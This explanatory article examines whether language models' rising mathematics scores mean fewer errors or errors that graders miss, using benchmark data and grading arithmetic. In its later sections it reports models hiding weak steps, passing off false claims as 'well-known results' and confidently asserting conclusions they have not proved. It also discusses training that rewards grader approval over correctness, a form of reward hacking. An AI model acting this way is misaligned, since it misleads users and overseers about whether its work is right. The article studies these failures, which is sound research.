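# Do language models make fewer mistakes in mathematics, or mistakes that are harder to find?

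## What does a rising mathematics score count, and what can it miss?

Large language models learn from large collections of text to produce text, and researchers often use mathematics to measure how well they reason. Researchers give a model a set of problems, and its score is the share of its solutions that are accepted as correct. The solutions may be compared with a list of answers, or checked by a mathematician, another language model or a program that checks proofs.

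The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is a contest of six problems that require full proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the testing platform MathArena, reports that the best model released before the 2025 contest earned just under 5% of the marks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 98% on the 2026 problems. A score can rise because the model is wrong less often, because the grader misses more of the model's mistakes, or both.

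### Answer keys, graded proofs and machine-checked proofs

*Proof or Bluff?* (2025), the study behind the 5% figure, divides mathematical tests into those that compare answers, those that grade a full proof and those in which a program verifies a formal proof. MathArena now runs all three.

A final-answer benchmark compares only the last number or expression with a key. One example is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 30 problems in MathArena's 2026 edition. A program can do the marking, so evaluators can test many models at low cost. Such a test registers only wrong final answers. A model that spots a pattern in small cases and guesses the right number gets full credit, and *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) presents a series of olympiad problems on which models reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning. The key can also be wrong, which penalises models that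 answered correctly. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, recalls that a substantial fraction of the original problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard unpublished problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, turned out to contain errors and that a corrected version replaced them.

In a proof benchmark, the grader has to check the whole argument for false or unsupported steps. Expert readers are slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use language models as graders, and the score then depends on which model they pick. On the 2026 USAMO, proofs by the model Claude Opus 4.6 earned 47% of the marks after human review. The same proofs earned 66% when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the only grader and 47% when GPT-5.4 was, so the 19-point gap comes entirely from the grading.

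For a machine-checked proof, the model writes its argument in a formal language such as Lean, in enough detail for a program to verify each step. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told Live Science (*"Proof by intimidation"*) that this in principle solves most of the problem of convincing but incorrect proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests whether models can prove or disprove, in Lean, 68 conjectures from the Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem.

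In this setting, any step that the program cannot verify counts as an error. *Proof or Bluff?* calls the method overly punitive because a minor slip can make an otherwise valid argument fail. Mistakes can also enter before the checking starts, when someone translates the problem into the formal language. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on ten results that Astra produced for open problems, notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original question.

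Scores from the three kinds of test are therefore hard to compare. GPT-5.5 earned 98% on the USAMO and 17% on ArXivLean, MathArena's set of machine-checked problems. Most of the gap probably reflects harder problems and the work of writing formal proofs, since ArXivLean problems come from recent research papers and can require thousands of lines of code. The gap is therefore not a good estimate of the share of informal proofs that would fail strict checking.

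### Fatal errors and repairable gaps

A proof can contain a mistake and still be sound in substance. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 model-written proofs and separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole chain of reasoning, from recoverable ones, which are local and can be fixed with a minor correction or an added justification. The experts had to read every proof to the end, whereas annotators for several earlier datasets had marked only the first error. Kong and colleagues considered the earlier method misleading because models often make small slips well before the step that ruins the proof.

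*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one wrong intermediate assertion can make a whole argument unsound, even when the rest is locally valid and nothing on the surface reveals the error.

First Proof is a project in which research mathematicians test AI systems on problems that they have solved but not yet published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) offered their referees four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and rejection. When some referees were unsure where minor revisions ended and major ones began, the editors told them to ask whether a mathematician who knows the field could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. If so, the solution needed only minor revisions, and it passed.

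Other evaluators use different standards. The prompt in *Right Is Not Enough* instructs a model grader to mark a proof as wrong if it contains any calculation error or logical flaw. The grading rules of *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) deduct one point out of seven for an easily fixed computational slip, but require a very poor grade for a solution that calls a nontrivial step trivial. Omitted steps are hard to grade because the claim may well be true and the reader cannot know whether the model could have proved it, and the corpus's rules resolve that doubt against the model.

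Researchers plant mistakes in proofs to learn how many a grader finds. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes 77 proofs, 71 of which contain planted errors. These include logical gaps (27 proofs), misapplied theorems (18), computational slips (8) and incomplete justifications (6). A proof in the last category is technically correct but does not explain all its conditions, so whether a grader who accepts it has missed an error depends on how much explanation the grading standard requires.

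A higher score can thus come from a more lenient definition of a solved problem. In October 2026 First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that coordinates several commercial models, had solved 9 of the 10 problems in its third batch, two more than in the second. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the pass threshold allows minor, easily corrected errors, so the 9 solutions may not all be flawless. The scoring had also changed between the batches. In the third, an incorrect solution could receive a negative score while a blank page received zero, which gave a system a reason to leave the page blank when it had no proof.

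### Error rate, detection rate and pass rate

Call a solution wrong if it contains at least one fatal error, whether or not anyone notices. By this definition a correct final number with a broken argument behind it is a wrong solution. Three quantities then determine the score:

- The error rate, e, is the share of all solutions that are wrong.
- The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong solutions that the grader marks as wrong.
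- The false-rejection rate, f, is the share of correct solutions that the grader marks as wrong.

The detection rate depends on the grader's expertise, the time available, and the mix of errors, so it can change for the same grader if the mix of errors changes.

Researchers use the term "false negative" for opposite errors. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), the false-negative rate is the share of valid proofs that a judge rejects, which is f. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges that monitor transaction software, a false negative is a fault that the judge missed, whose rate corresponds to 1 − d. The terms "false acceptance" (of a wrong solution) and "false rejection" (of a correct one) avoid this confusion.

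A grader accepts most correct solutions and some wrong ones, and the pass rate adds the two groups:

pass rate = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)

The second term, e(1 − d), is the share of solutions that are undetected errors. Statisticians have long used this relation for imperfect tests of all kinds, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model graders. If the grader never rejects a correct solution, f is zero and the formula shrinks to 1 − ed. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong is then

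e(1 − d) / (1 − ed)

If an old model gets 40 of every 100 solutions wrong and a grader catches 90% of the wrong ones, the grader rejects 36 solutions and accepts 64, of which 4 are wrong. If the grader then accepts about 90% of a new model's solutions, at least three different situations could explain the score.

| Case | e | d | Pass rate | Correct per 100 | Undetected errors per 100 | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong |
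|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.40 | 0.90 | 64% | 60 | 4 | 6% |
| New model, fewer errors | 0.11 | 0.90 | 90% | 89 | 1 | 1% |
| New model, half as many errors but harder to find | 0.20 | 0.50 | 90% | 80 | 10 | 11% |
| New model, no gain in correctness | 0.40 | 0.25 | 90% | 60 | 30 | 33% |

In each of the new cases, the grader accepts about 90 solutions and rejects about 10. The pass rate can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the product of e and d. In the middle case the model has improved, producing 80 correct solutions compared with its predecessor's 60. But one in nine of its accepted solutions is wrong, compared with one in sixteen before, so a user who relies on accepted solutions is worse off in that respect.

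When f is zero, the error rate is at least the share of rejected solutions, so a pass rate of 90% implies at least 10 wrong solutions in 100. A very large gain in the score is also hard to explain by missed errors alone. If 95% of olympiad solutions had still been wrong in 2026, a score of 98%, treated as a pass rate, would require graders to have missed about 98 of every 100 wrong solutions, even though the MathArena team reviewed every solution by hand. Most of the climb from 5% to 98% must therefore reflect better mathematics. The score is least certain near the top of the scale, where graders catch so few errors that the undetected ones could easily outnumber them. A perfect score means either that the model made no errors or that the grader found none. *Catching One in Five* makes the equivalent point about its own judges. When a judge with poor detection reports almost no faults, the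 report gives no indication of how many there are.

Graders can also reject correct solutions. Kong and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as a grader, and it rejected about 21% of the valid proofs, though they had chosen proofs because they were hard to judge. If the grader in the example above rejected 20% of correct solutions, the old model would pass 52% instead of 64%. Its score could then return to 64% without any drop in errors if it wrote in a style that was easier for the grader to follow.

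An evaluator who knows d and f can solve the formula for the error rate:

e = (1 − f − pass rate) / (d − f)

The difference in the denominator measures how well the grader tells wrong solutions from correct ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small. If a grader rejects wrong and correct solutions at nearly the same rate, the score gives almost no information about e. In practice, d and f have to come from a separate sample of solutions that experts have already judged correct or wrong.

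### Why the remaining errors may be harder to find

Even if models make fewer errors, there are reasons to expect that graders will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

Conspicuous errors disappear first because developers can easily find them and train them away. Suppose that 100 solutions from an old model include 30 with conspicuous errors and 10 with subtle ones, and that for a newer model the numbers fall to 5 and 8. Subtle errors then rise from 25% of all errors to 62%. A referee who reads only the failures may well report that the model's mistakes have become harder to find, even though the number of subtle errors has fallen.

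If the grader catches every conspicuous error and half of the subtle ones, the pass rate rises from 65% to 91%. The detection rate falls from 88% to 69%, even though the grader is as good as before at catching each kind of error. The number of undetected errors also falls, from 5 to 4. A falling detection rate therefore doesn't prove that users face more hidden mistakes.

There is some evidence that the kinds of mistakes models make change as the models improve. *RefGrader* (2025) reports fewer naive errors, such as trying to prove a general claim by example, in olympiad solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro that its evaluators labelled. Kong and colleagues compared the failures of GPT-5.5 with those of a much weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B. Strategy errors, in which the model misreads the problem or pursues the wrong goal, made up 27% of the weaker model's failures and 44% of GPT-5.5's, although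 their number fell from 48 to 41. Reasoning errors fell more sharply, from 81 to 26.

The data do not show that this shift leaves better models with the errors that graders find hardest to catch. When the same two models graded other proofs, nearly 90% of the wrong proofs they accepted contained errors of reasoning or structure, the kinds that the stronger model makes less often. But those kinds may have been the most common in the test, and the comparison between the models included only failures that an automatic grader had caught.

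Problems and proofs may also become harder to check. As models master contest problems, evaluators move on to research questions, which fewer people can referee. First Proof accepted problems with human proofs of up to 5 pages in its first batch, 8 in its second and 12 in its third. Its organisers did not formally grade the first batch. They soon found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to an article from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. OpenAI at first believed that at least six of its ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians then identified potential holes in at least one of the six, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

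Length is only part of what makes errors hard to find. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes crucial mistakes buried deep inside tedious calculations. The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* reports that Tao finds the errors subtle until he spots them and then "really stupid", of a kind no human would make. A good referee can miss even an elementary error, because referees have learned from human authors where mistakes tend to occur. In the arithmetic, an error counts as subtle if a given grader is likely to miss it, however elementary it is.

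A more troubling possibility is that the model is being optimised for the grader's approval. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model produces many solutions and the training procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends on a grader's acceptance, a wrong proof that the grader accepts receives the same reward as a correct one. Developers create a similar pressure without any training when they let a grader choose the best of many attempts. Unlike the removal of conspicuous errors, optimising for plausibility can add subtle errors, so the 10 in the example might become 15.

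Several observations fit this account. Referees for Abouzaid and colleagues repeatedly reported that the AI solutions treated routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that its model grader too readily accepted sophisticated but incorrect frameworks. Tao told Live Science that bad mathematicians used to be bad mathematical writers too, but that with AI, the quality of the writing no longer signals the quality of the mathematics. Koren tried three ways of working with models on one problem in economic theory and found that the most finished-looking result was the least verified. Because this is a single example with unverified mathematics, it can show only that this happens.

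None of this shows that training for approval is the cause. With or without that training, a model that learned to write from human papers would sound competent even when it is wrong, and human authors also skip hard steps. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to vary the reward while keeping the problems and base model the same.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The possible explanations lead to different expectations, provided that the evaluator looks beyond the pass rate.

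| If the score rises because... | Error rate e | Detection rate d | Undetected errors per 100 solutions | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model makes fewer errors of every kind, in equal proportion | falls | stays the same | fall in step with e | falls |
| the model makes fewer errors, above all fewer conspicuous ones | falls | falls | fall, or stay level | falls |
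| solutions have become harder to check | stays the same or rises | falls | rise | rises |
| the model has learned to satisfy the grader without becoming more correct | stays the same | falls, most of all for the grader used in training | rise | rises |

Real models may combine several of these rows. Undetected errors then become more numerous only if the share of missed errors, 1 − d, grows by a larger factor than e shrinks. In the middle case of the 90% example, the model halved its errors, but the share that the grader missed grew fivefold, from 10% to 50%, so undetected errors rose from 4 to 10 in every 100 solutions. If that share had only doubled, to 20%, undetected errors would have stayed at 4.

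## How often is a correct final answer reached by wrong reasoning?

On a final-answer benchmark, the undetected errors are the solutions that contain a fatal error and still end in the right number or expression.

### How a wrong argument can reach the right answer

The first problem of the 2024 Putnam Competition, a contest for undergraduates in North America, asks for which positive integers n there exist positive integers a, b and c such that

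2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to a problem that asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. The model correctly answered that only n = 1 works, and it found a solution for that case. For larger n, it tested only n = 2 with a = 1 and b = 2, which would require c² = 3.5. It then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n ≥ 2.

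A valid proof has to rule out infinitely many cases, but it takes only a few lines. For n ≥ 3, b must be even because the other two terms are, which forces a and then c to be even too. Halving all three numbers gives a smaller solution, which can be halved in the same way. Positive integers cannot be halved forever, so no solution exists. A similar argument with divisibility by 3 settles n = 2. The model's answer contains none of this reasoning, and its single trial would not have revealed a solution for n = 5 if one had existed.

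A model can also reach the right answer without valid reasoning in other ways. It may compute the first few terms of a sequence, spot a formula and never prove it. Two mistakes can also cancel. For example, someone who works out 10 + (−3)² may take the square to be −9, then subtract it instead of adding it, and get the correct answer, 19. A model may also remember the answer from its training data. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that asks for the smallest positive integer missing from all the problem statements of a contest. Nobody could work this out without seeing the problem statements, but GPT-5 gave the right number.

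Evaluators try to make correct guesses unlikely. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, left out 111 of 326 Putnam problems because their answers were too easy to guess. A model is unlikely to guess a long or unusual answer by luck, but it can still reach one by extending an unproved pattern or by numerical search.

### Measurements from 2024 and 2025

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early large measurement in *ProcessBench*. They collected solutions from twelve open models of the Qwen and Llama families and asked annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics to mark the first wrong step. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, until three gave the same verdict. The team dropped the solutions that never reached this agreement, about 30% of the total.

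Among solutions with a correct final answer, the annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The share was 18.8% for the competition problems in MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets.

These figures count any wrong step, including slips a reader could easily fix, so the share of solutions with fatal errors must be lower. Including the dropped solutions could raise or lower the figures. Annotators also found errors harder to locate in harder problems. Among the flawed solutions the team kept, the first three annotators named the same first error in 67% of GSM8K cases and 48% of Omni-MATH cases.

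Arcuschin and colleagues tested six models, two each from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, on 215 Putnam problems. One model in each pair was a "thinking" model, which reasons at length before it answers. For every right answer, a model judge searched the solution for a plainly illogical step that the conclusion depended on and whose flaw was not acknowledged. The researchers then checked the flagged solutions by hand.

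They confirmed such shortcuts in 18.8% of the right answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4.4% from the same model with extended thinking on, and 1.2% from DeepSeek R1. The thinking model had the lower rate in all three pairs. The samples are small, however. The 18.8% is 13 of 69 right answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 29%. The rates are lower than those in *ProcessBench*, but the definition is much stricter, so the difference doesn't show that models had improved since 2024.

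A follow-up experiment suggests that most bad reasoning of this kind leads to a wrong answer, so a final-answer test catches it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made two more attempts at each of the 13 problems on which it had used a shortcut. It used shortcuts in 17 of the 26 new solutions, and only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer. A check against a correct answer key would have rejected the other 12, or about 70%.

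Arcuschin and colleagues also suggest that the strongest models are aware of their illogical steps, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reviewing its own solutions in a separate conversation, identified such a step in all 13 solutions that had one. But it also objected to steps in 40 other right answers in which the researchers had confirmed no shortcut. A reviewer that objects to 53 of 69 solutions will flag the 13 bad ones fairly often even if it can't tell them from the others.

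In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on proofs instead of final answers. Their RFMDataset has 200 proof problems, from middle-school to undergraduate level. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the proofs, and ten reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 14% and 59.5%, at a time when a leading model could score about 90% on a final-answer contest. Newer versions usually did better. OpenAI's o1 scored 14% and its successor o3 scored 32.5%, but Gemini 3 Pro, which the team added later, scored 56.5%, no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

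The 90% and 59.5% figures come from different problems, and a proof requires more than an answer, so the gap between them does not measure how many right answers were reached by wrong reasoning. On average, 54% of the failed proofs in the dataset were incomplete, 44% contained an invalid deduction, 32% relied on a vague argument and 28% on a hidden assumption (a proof could have several flaws). Only 7% drew a general conclusion from a few cases, as Claude did in the Putnam problem. Models told to write a proof mostly failed by leaving things out or getting a single step wrong, and the final answer can be correct despite either fault.

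The judge's verdicts agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 240 proofs. In the paper's preprint, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the remaining disagreements to the judge's strictness. The judge marked a proof as incomplete if it correctly used an unfamiliar theorem without proving that theorem. Some of the 54% may therefore be valid proofs.

### Has the gap narrowed in 2026?

The newest measurement is *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Some of the problems came from contests and others from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. A panel of three language models then looked for shortcuts, meaning solutions in which the model guessed, searched or fitted a formula instead of carrying out the derivation the problem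 was meant to test. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer.

The panel flagged the smallest share of correct answers for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (8.2%) and the largest for GPT-4.1 (44.1%), an older model included for comparison. It flagged 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The table compares an older model with a newer one from each of two developers. Its first three columns of figures are numbers per 100 solutions, and the share caught by the answer key is calculated from the published results.

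| Model | Right answers | Flagged as shortcuts | Flagged, with a right answer | Share of flagged solutions caught by the answer key | Share of right answers that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 60.4 | 4.4 | 93% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 22.0 | 10.1 | 54% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 50.3 | 4.5 | 91% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 22.7 | 10.9 | 52% | 24% |

The newer models take far fewer shortcuts, but their shortcuts lead to the right answer much more often, presumably because stronger models guess better. Checking answers against the key therefore detects a smaller share of the shortcuts, and the number it misses more than doubles. Even so, a randomly chosen right answer from a newer model is less likely to rest on a shortcut, because these models reach so many more right answers without one.

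Only part of this result is secure, because the panel makes mistakes. Ren and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human experts and found that it caught 61% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the legitimate solutions. They treat all their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it falsely reported. That was true in the experts' sample, where 35% of the solutions were shortcuts. A set with fewer shortcuts has more legitimate solutions to flag by mistake, and at these error rates the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever their true share is below about 30%.

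The earlier formula for the error rate allows a rough correction, taking d as 0.61, f as 0.17 and the pass rate as the share of right answers that the panel did not flag. The share of shortcuts among right answers still falls for both developers, from about 61% for GPT-4.1 to 9% for GPT-5.5, and from 27% to 16% between the two DeepSeek models. The number of shortcuts that pass the answer key, which rose for both developers before the correction, now falls from about 6 to 4.5 per 100 solutions for the OpenAI models but still rises from about 4 to 7 for DeepSeek's. The correction is uncertain, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems and so can't have a false-alarm rate of 17% everywhere.

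A solution that takes a shortcut in this sense can still be valid. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the search replaced the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves that the answer is right, and the solution contains no fatal error. The panel also did not look for ordinary mistakes within suitable derivations, so the share of right answers with invalid reasoning could be lower or higher than the share with shortcuts.

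In most comparisons between versions of the same model, the newer version uses shortcuts in a smaller share of its solutions. Ren and colleagues had a single outside judge score each family on a common set of problems. The share of all solutions with shortcuts fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between versions 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with version 4.8, which also got fewer answers right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) likewise finds that the gap between right answers and right reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models. It contrasts this with a 2024 study in which the gap grew with model size.

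The gap has therefore probably narrowed for a given set of problems, but it tends to widen again when evaluators move to harder ones. Across all the models that Ren and colleagues tested, the panel found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% for contest problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam. Among only the strongest current versions in each family, the rate still rose from 2.2% to 16.1% and then 26.3%.

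They also told the models to avoid shortcuts and to decline any problem they could not solve rigorously. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the strictest version of this instruction lowered the share of right answers from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the models declined 27.3% of the problems. Right answers without a flagged shortcut fell from 41.2% to 35.2% of all problems. Slightly more than half of the drop in right answers therefore came from shortcuts. The rest came from solutions that the panel had considered legitimate, so the instruction also discouraged some honest work.

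### When the answer key is wrong

All of this assumes that the answer key is right. One Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, none containing a number larger than 3. But (9, 2) also works, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 gave a condition that covers every valid pair, but a model grader followed its instruction to trust the key and marked the answer wrong.

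Ballon and colleagues found this case while cleaning up Omni-MATH. A mathematician reviewed all 4,428 problems twice, and the team edited 14.6% of the problem statements. They set aside 5.6% as unsuitable for checking against an answer key, for instance because a figure was missing or the problem asked for a proof. After this cleanup, the team examined 100 GPT-5 answers on which two model graders disagreed. The dataset was at fault in 14 cases, with 11 wrong or incomplete keys and 3 ill-posed problems.

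In nearly all the other disagreements, the weaker grader was wrong, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. In one case it treated a fraction and its simplified form as different answers.

FrontierMath had more serious faults. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, an update released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7.

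Some errors were in the question rather than the answer key. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, several models correctly solved one public problem exactly as it was worded, but the wording contained an error. Their answer was 281,718,171,540, which they are very unlikely to have guessed.

Faulty answer keys mostly lower scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose after the correction, while the models' ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected Tier 4. If each of the 19 faults in the old version had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62% there.

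Errors in the answer keys distort scores most near the top of the scale. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong, the errors are spread evenly over the problems, and no model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

| Answers that are in fact right | Reported score | Actual errors per 100 | Apparent errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 40 | 43.0 |
| 90% | 85.5% | 10 | 14.5 |
| 96% | 91.2% | 4 | 8.8 |
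| 98% | 93.1% | 2 | 6.9 |

Errors in the answer key hardly matter for the weakest model. For the strongest, about five of every seven apparent mistakes are right answers marked wrong, so a researcher who studied its failures would mostly find errors in the key. When a model's true accuracy rises from 96% to 98%, its errors halve, but its apparent errors fall by only about a fifth, so progress seems to stall. In this example, a model can score above 95% only by reproducing some of the key's mistakes, so a higher score would suggest that it had seen the key or shared its author's misconceptions.

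Wrong answer keys lower a model's score and invalid shortcuts raise it, so each can hide the other's effect. For example, a model might solve 80 of 100 problems soundly, get another 10 right by invalid shortcuts, and fail the rest. If a tenth of the keys are wrong, spread evenly across the problems, the model scores 81%. That is close to the 80% it solved soundly, even though 8 sound solutions were marked wrong and 9 unsound ones were marked right.

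### What a final-answer score establishes

When final answers are checked against a correct key, a model can't raise its score by writing confidently or hiding a weak step in a long calculation. If the problems are also new and the answers hard to guess, a rising score means that the model reaches the right answer more often.

The score also sets an upper limit on how many problems the model solved soundly. GPT-5.5 got 48% of the answers right in the test by Ren and colleagues, so it solved at most 48% of the problems by valid reasoning, unless the answer key had errors. The score doesn't show how far below that limit the true figure is. The panel's verdicts suggest 38%, but they don't count ordinary errors in the derivations. Zheng and colleagues noted that training a model only on right final answers has the same limitation.

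Outside a benchmark there is no answer key, so a user has to judge an answer by the argument for it. On these hard problems, how the argument looked was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. GPT-5.5's answers were right in 46% of the solutions that the panel flagged as shortcuts and in 49% of the others. Either the panel often misjudged which solutions were shortcuts, or many of the derivations that looked proper contained other kinds of mistakes.

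## Do experts find fewer errors in the proofs of newer models?

Experts who grade a whole proof can mark down a bad argument even when the final answer is right, but on contest problems they now deduct very few points. The best model in *Proof or Bluff?* (March 2025) scored just under 5% on the USAMO. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model scored 35 points out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO problems. Both contests have 42 points, so graders took about 40 points off the best model in early 2025, 7 off OpenAI's model and about 1 off GPT-5.5.

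The problems change every year, but not by enough to explain such a difference. When a model loses only one point, evaluators can no longer learn from a contest which kinds of error remain, so they have turned to problems from mathematical research, where experts still find many mistakes.

### Errors by kind in IMProofBench

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on research-level problems. The benchmark has since grown to 77 problems by 44 mathematicians, who describe 23 of the problems as open research questions, and its results now include models from 2026. Models can search the web, run code and use mathematical software before they submit a proof.

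The mathematician who wrote a problem also grades the proofs, using the sample solution and without seeing the models' names. Grades run from 0 for no progress to 3 for a complete solution. The grader also records whether the proof contains any of four kinds of mistake: invalid logic, references to theorems or papers that do not exist, calculation errors, and basic misunderstandings of a concept. Mathematicians know where the difficulty of their own problems lies, so they should miss fewer errors than other readers, and they may also reject fewer correct proofs. When other mathematicians regraded some of the solutions, they sometimes marked a proof as wrong because they did not know that a cited result was real.

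GPT-5.4 completely solved 49% of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 32%. Invalid logic was the most common mistake. It was especially frequent in Claude Opus 4.6, appearing in 40% of its responses, while the other three kinds of mistake stayed well below 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 did not completely solve 68% of the problems, so at least 28% of its responses fell short even though the grader recorded no invalid logic in them. GPT-5.4 made some progress on all but 9% of the problems.

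These three models date from early 2026 and come from different developers, so the comparison does not show how errors change from one generation to the next. Newer versions do better on the benchmark's final-answer questions. OpenAI's score rose from 54.5% with GPT-5 to 73.5% with GPT-5.2, and Google's from 39.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.6% with Gemini 3 Pro. For proofs, the results show only that invalid logic is still common and other kinds of mistake are fairly rare. That fits poorly with the comparison by Kong and colleagues, in which reasoning errors fell faster than strategy errors between a weak model and GPT-5.5. But the two teams define their categories differently, and a grader for IMProofBench might count a misguided strategy as invalid logic.

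Graders also disagree about the categories. Two graders marking the same solution agreed only 67% of the time on whether it contained invalid logic, the lowest agreement for any category. Two graders who each flagged 40% of solutions at random would agree 52% of the time. A modest change in the share of logical errors from one model to the next could therefore come from the graders rather than the models.

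Schmitt and colleagues also report that a flawed proof often contains a single false claim or unjustified simplification that makes the problem much easier, and that the model may introduce it as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes take the same shortcut, so a user who compares their answers may mistake the agreement for confirmation. The models almost never declined to answer, even on the open problems.

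One problem asks for a formula that counts graphs of a certain kind with exactly three edges, for each value of a parameter g, starting at 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly worked out the first three counts (2, 9 and 21), then asserted that the formula must be quadratic. A quadratic can fit any three values, so the counts were no evidence for this. The quadratic gives 38 for g = 5, but the correct formula, a cubic that varies with the remainder when g is divided by 6, gives 34. A reader could have found the mistake by working out this fourth count, but not by checking only the first three.

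### First Proof's first batch

In *First Proof*, published in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions that had come up in their own research. They posted their answers in encrypted form and revealed them on 13 February. They did not consider the questions a benchmark because they had specified no formal grading scheme.

In their own trials, the organisers used publicly available models and allowed one attempt per question. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten questions, but experts judged only two correct, according to The Sociable.

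On 14 February, OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems by an unreleased model that it was still training. It at first counted six of the proofs as likely to be correct (problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). Within a week, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, it concluded that its proof for problem 2 was wrong. The original count had drawn on feedback from experts, so the wrong proof had passed at least one round of expert feedback. The error rate among the six proofs that OpenAI endorsed was therefore at least one in six.

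OpenAI's result does not measure how often the model errs. OpenAI says its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts commented. For some problems, they chose the best of several attempts. The number of failed attempts behind each published proof is unknown.

In this episode, successive versions of the model attempted the same problems, which avoids the usual difficulty that newer models face different ones. An early version solved problems 9 and 10, and the company believes later versions solved at least three more as training went on. This is weaker evidence than a blind comparison because the same staff prompted the model and judged its progress.

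### First Proof's second batch

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran all four systems themselves, with one attempt per problem, a limit of 24 hours and no human help. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt for each problem. ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and UCLA's Moonshot Harness used the same model inside larger programs. In ProofCouncil, for example, one copy of the model writes a proof and another criticises it. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

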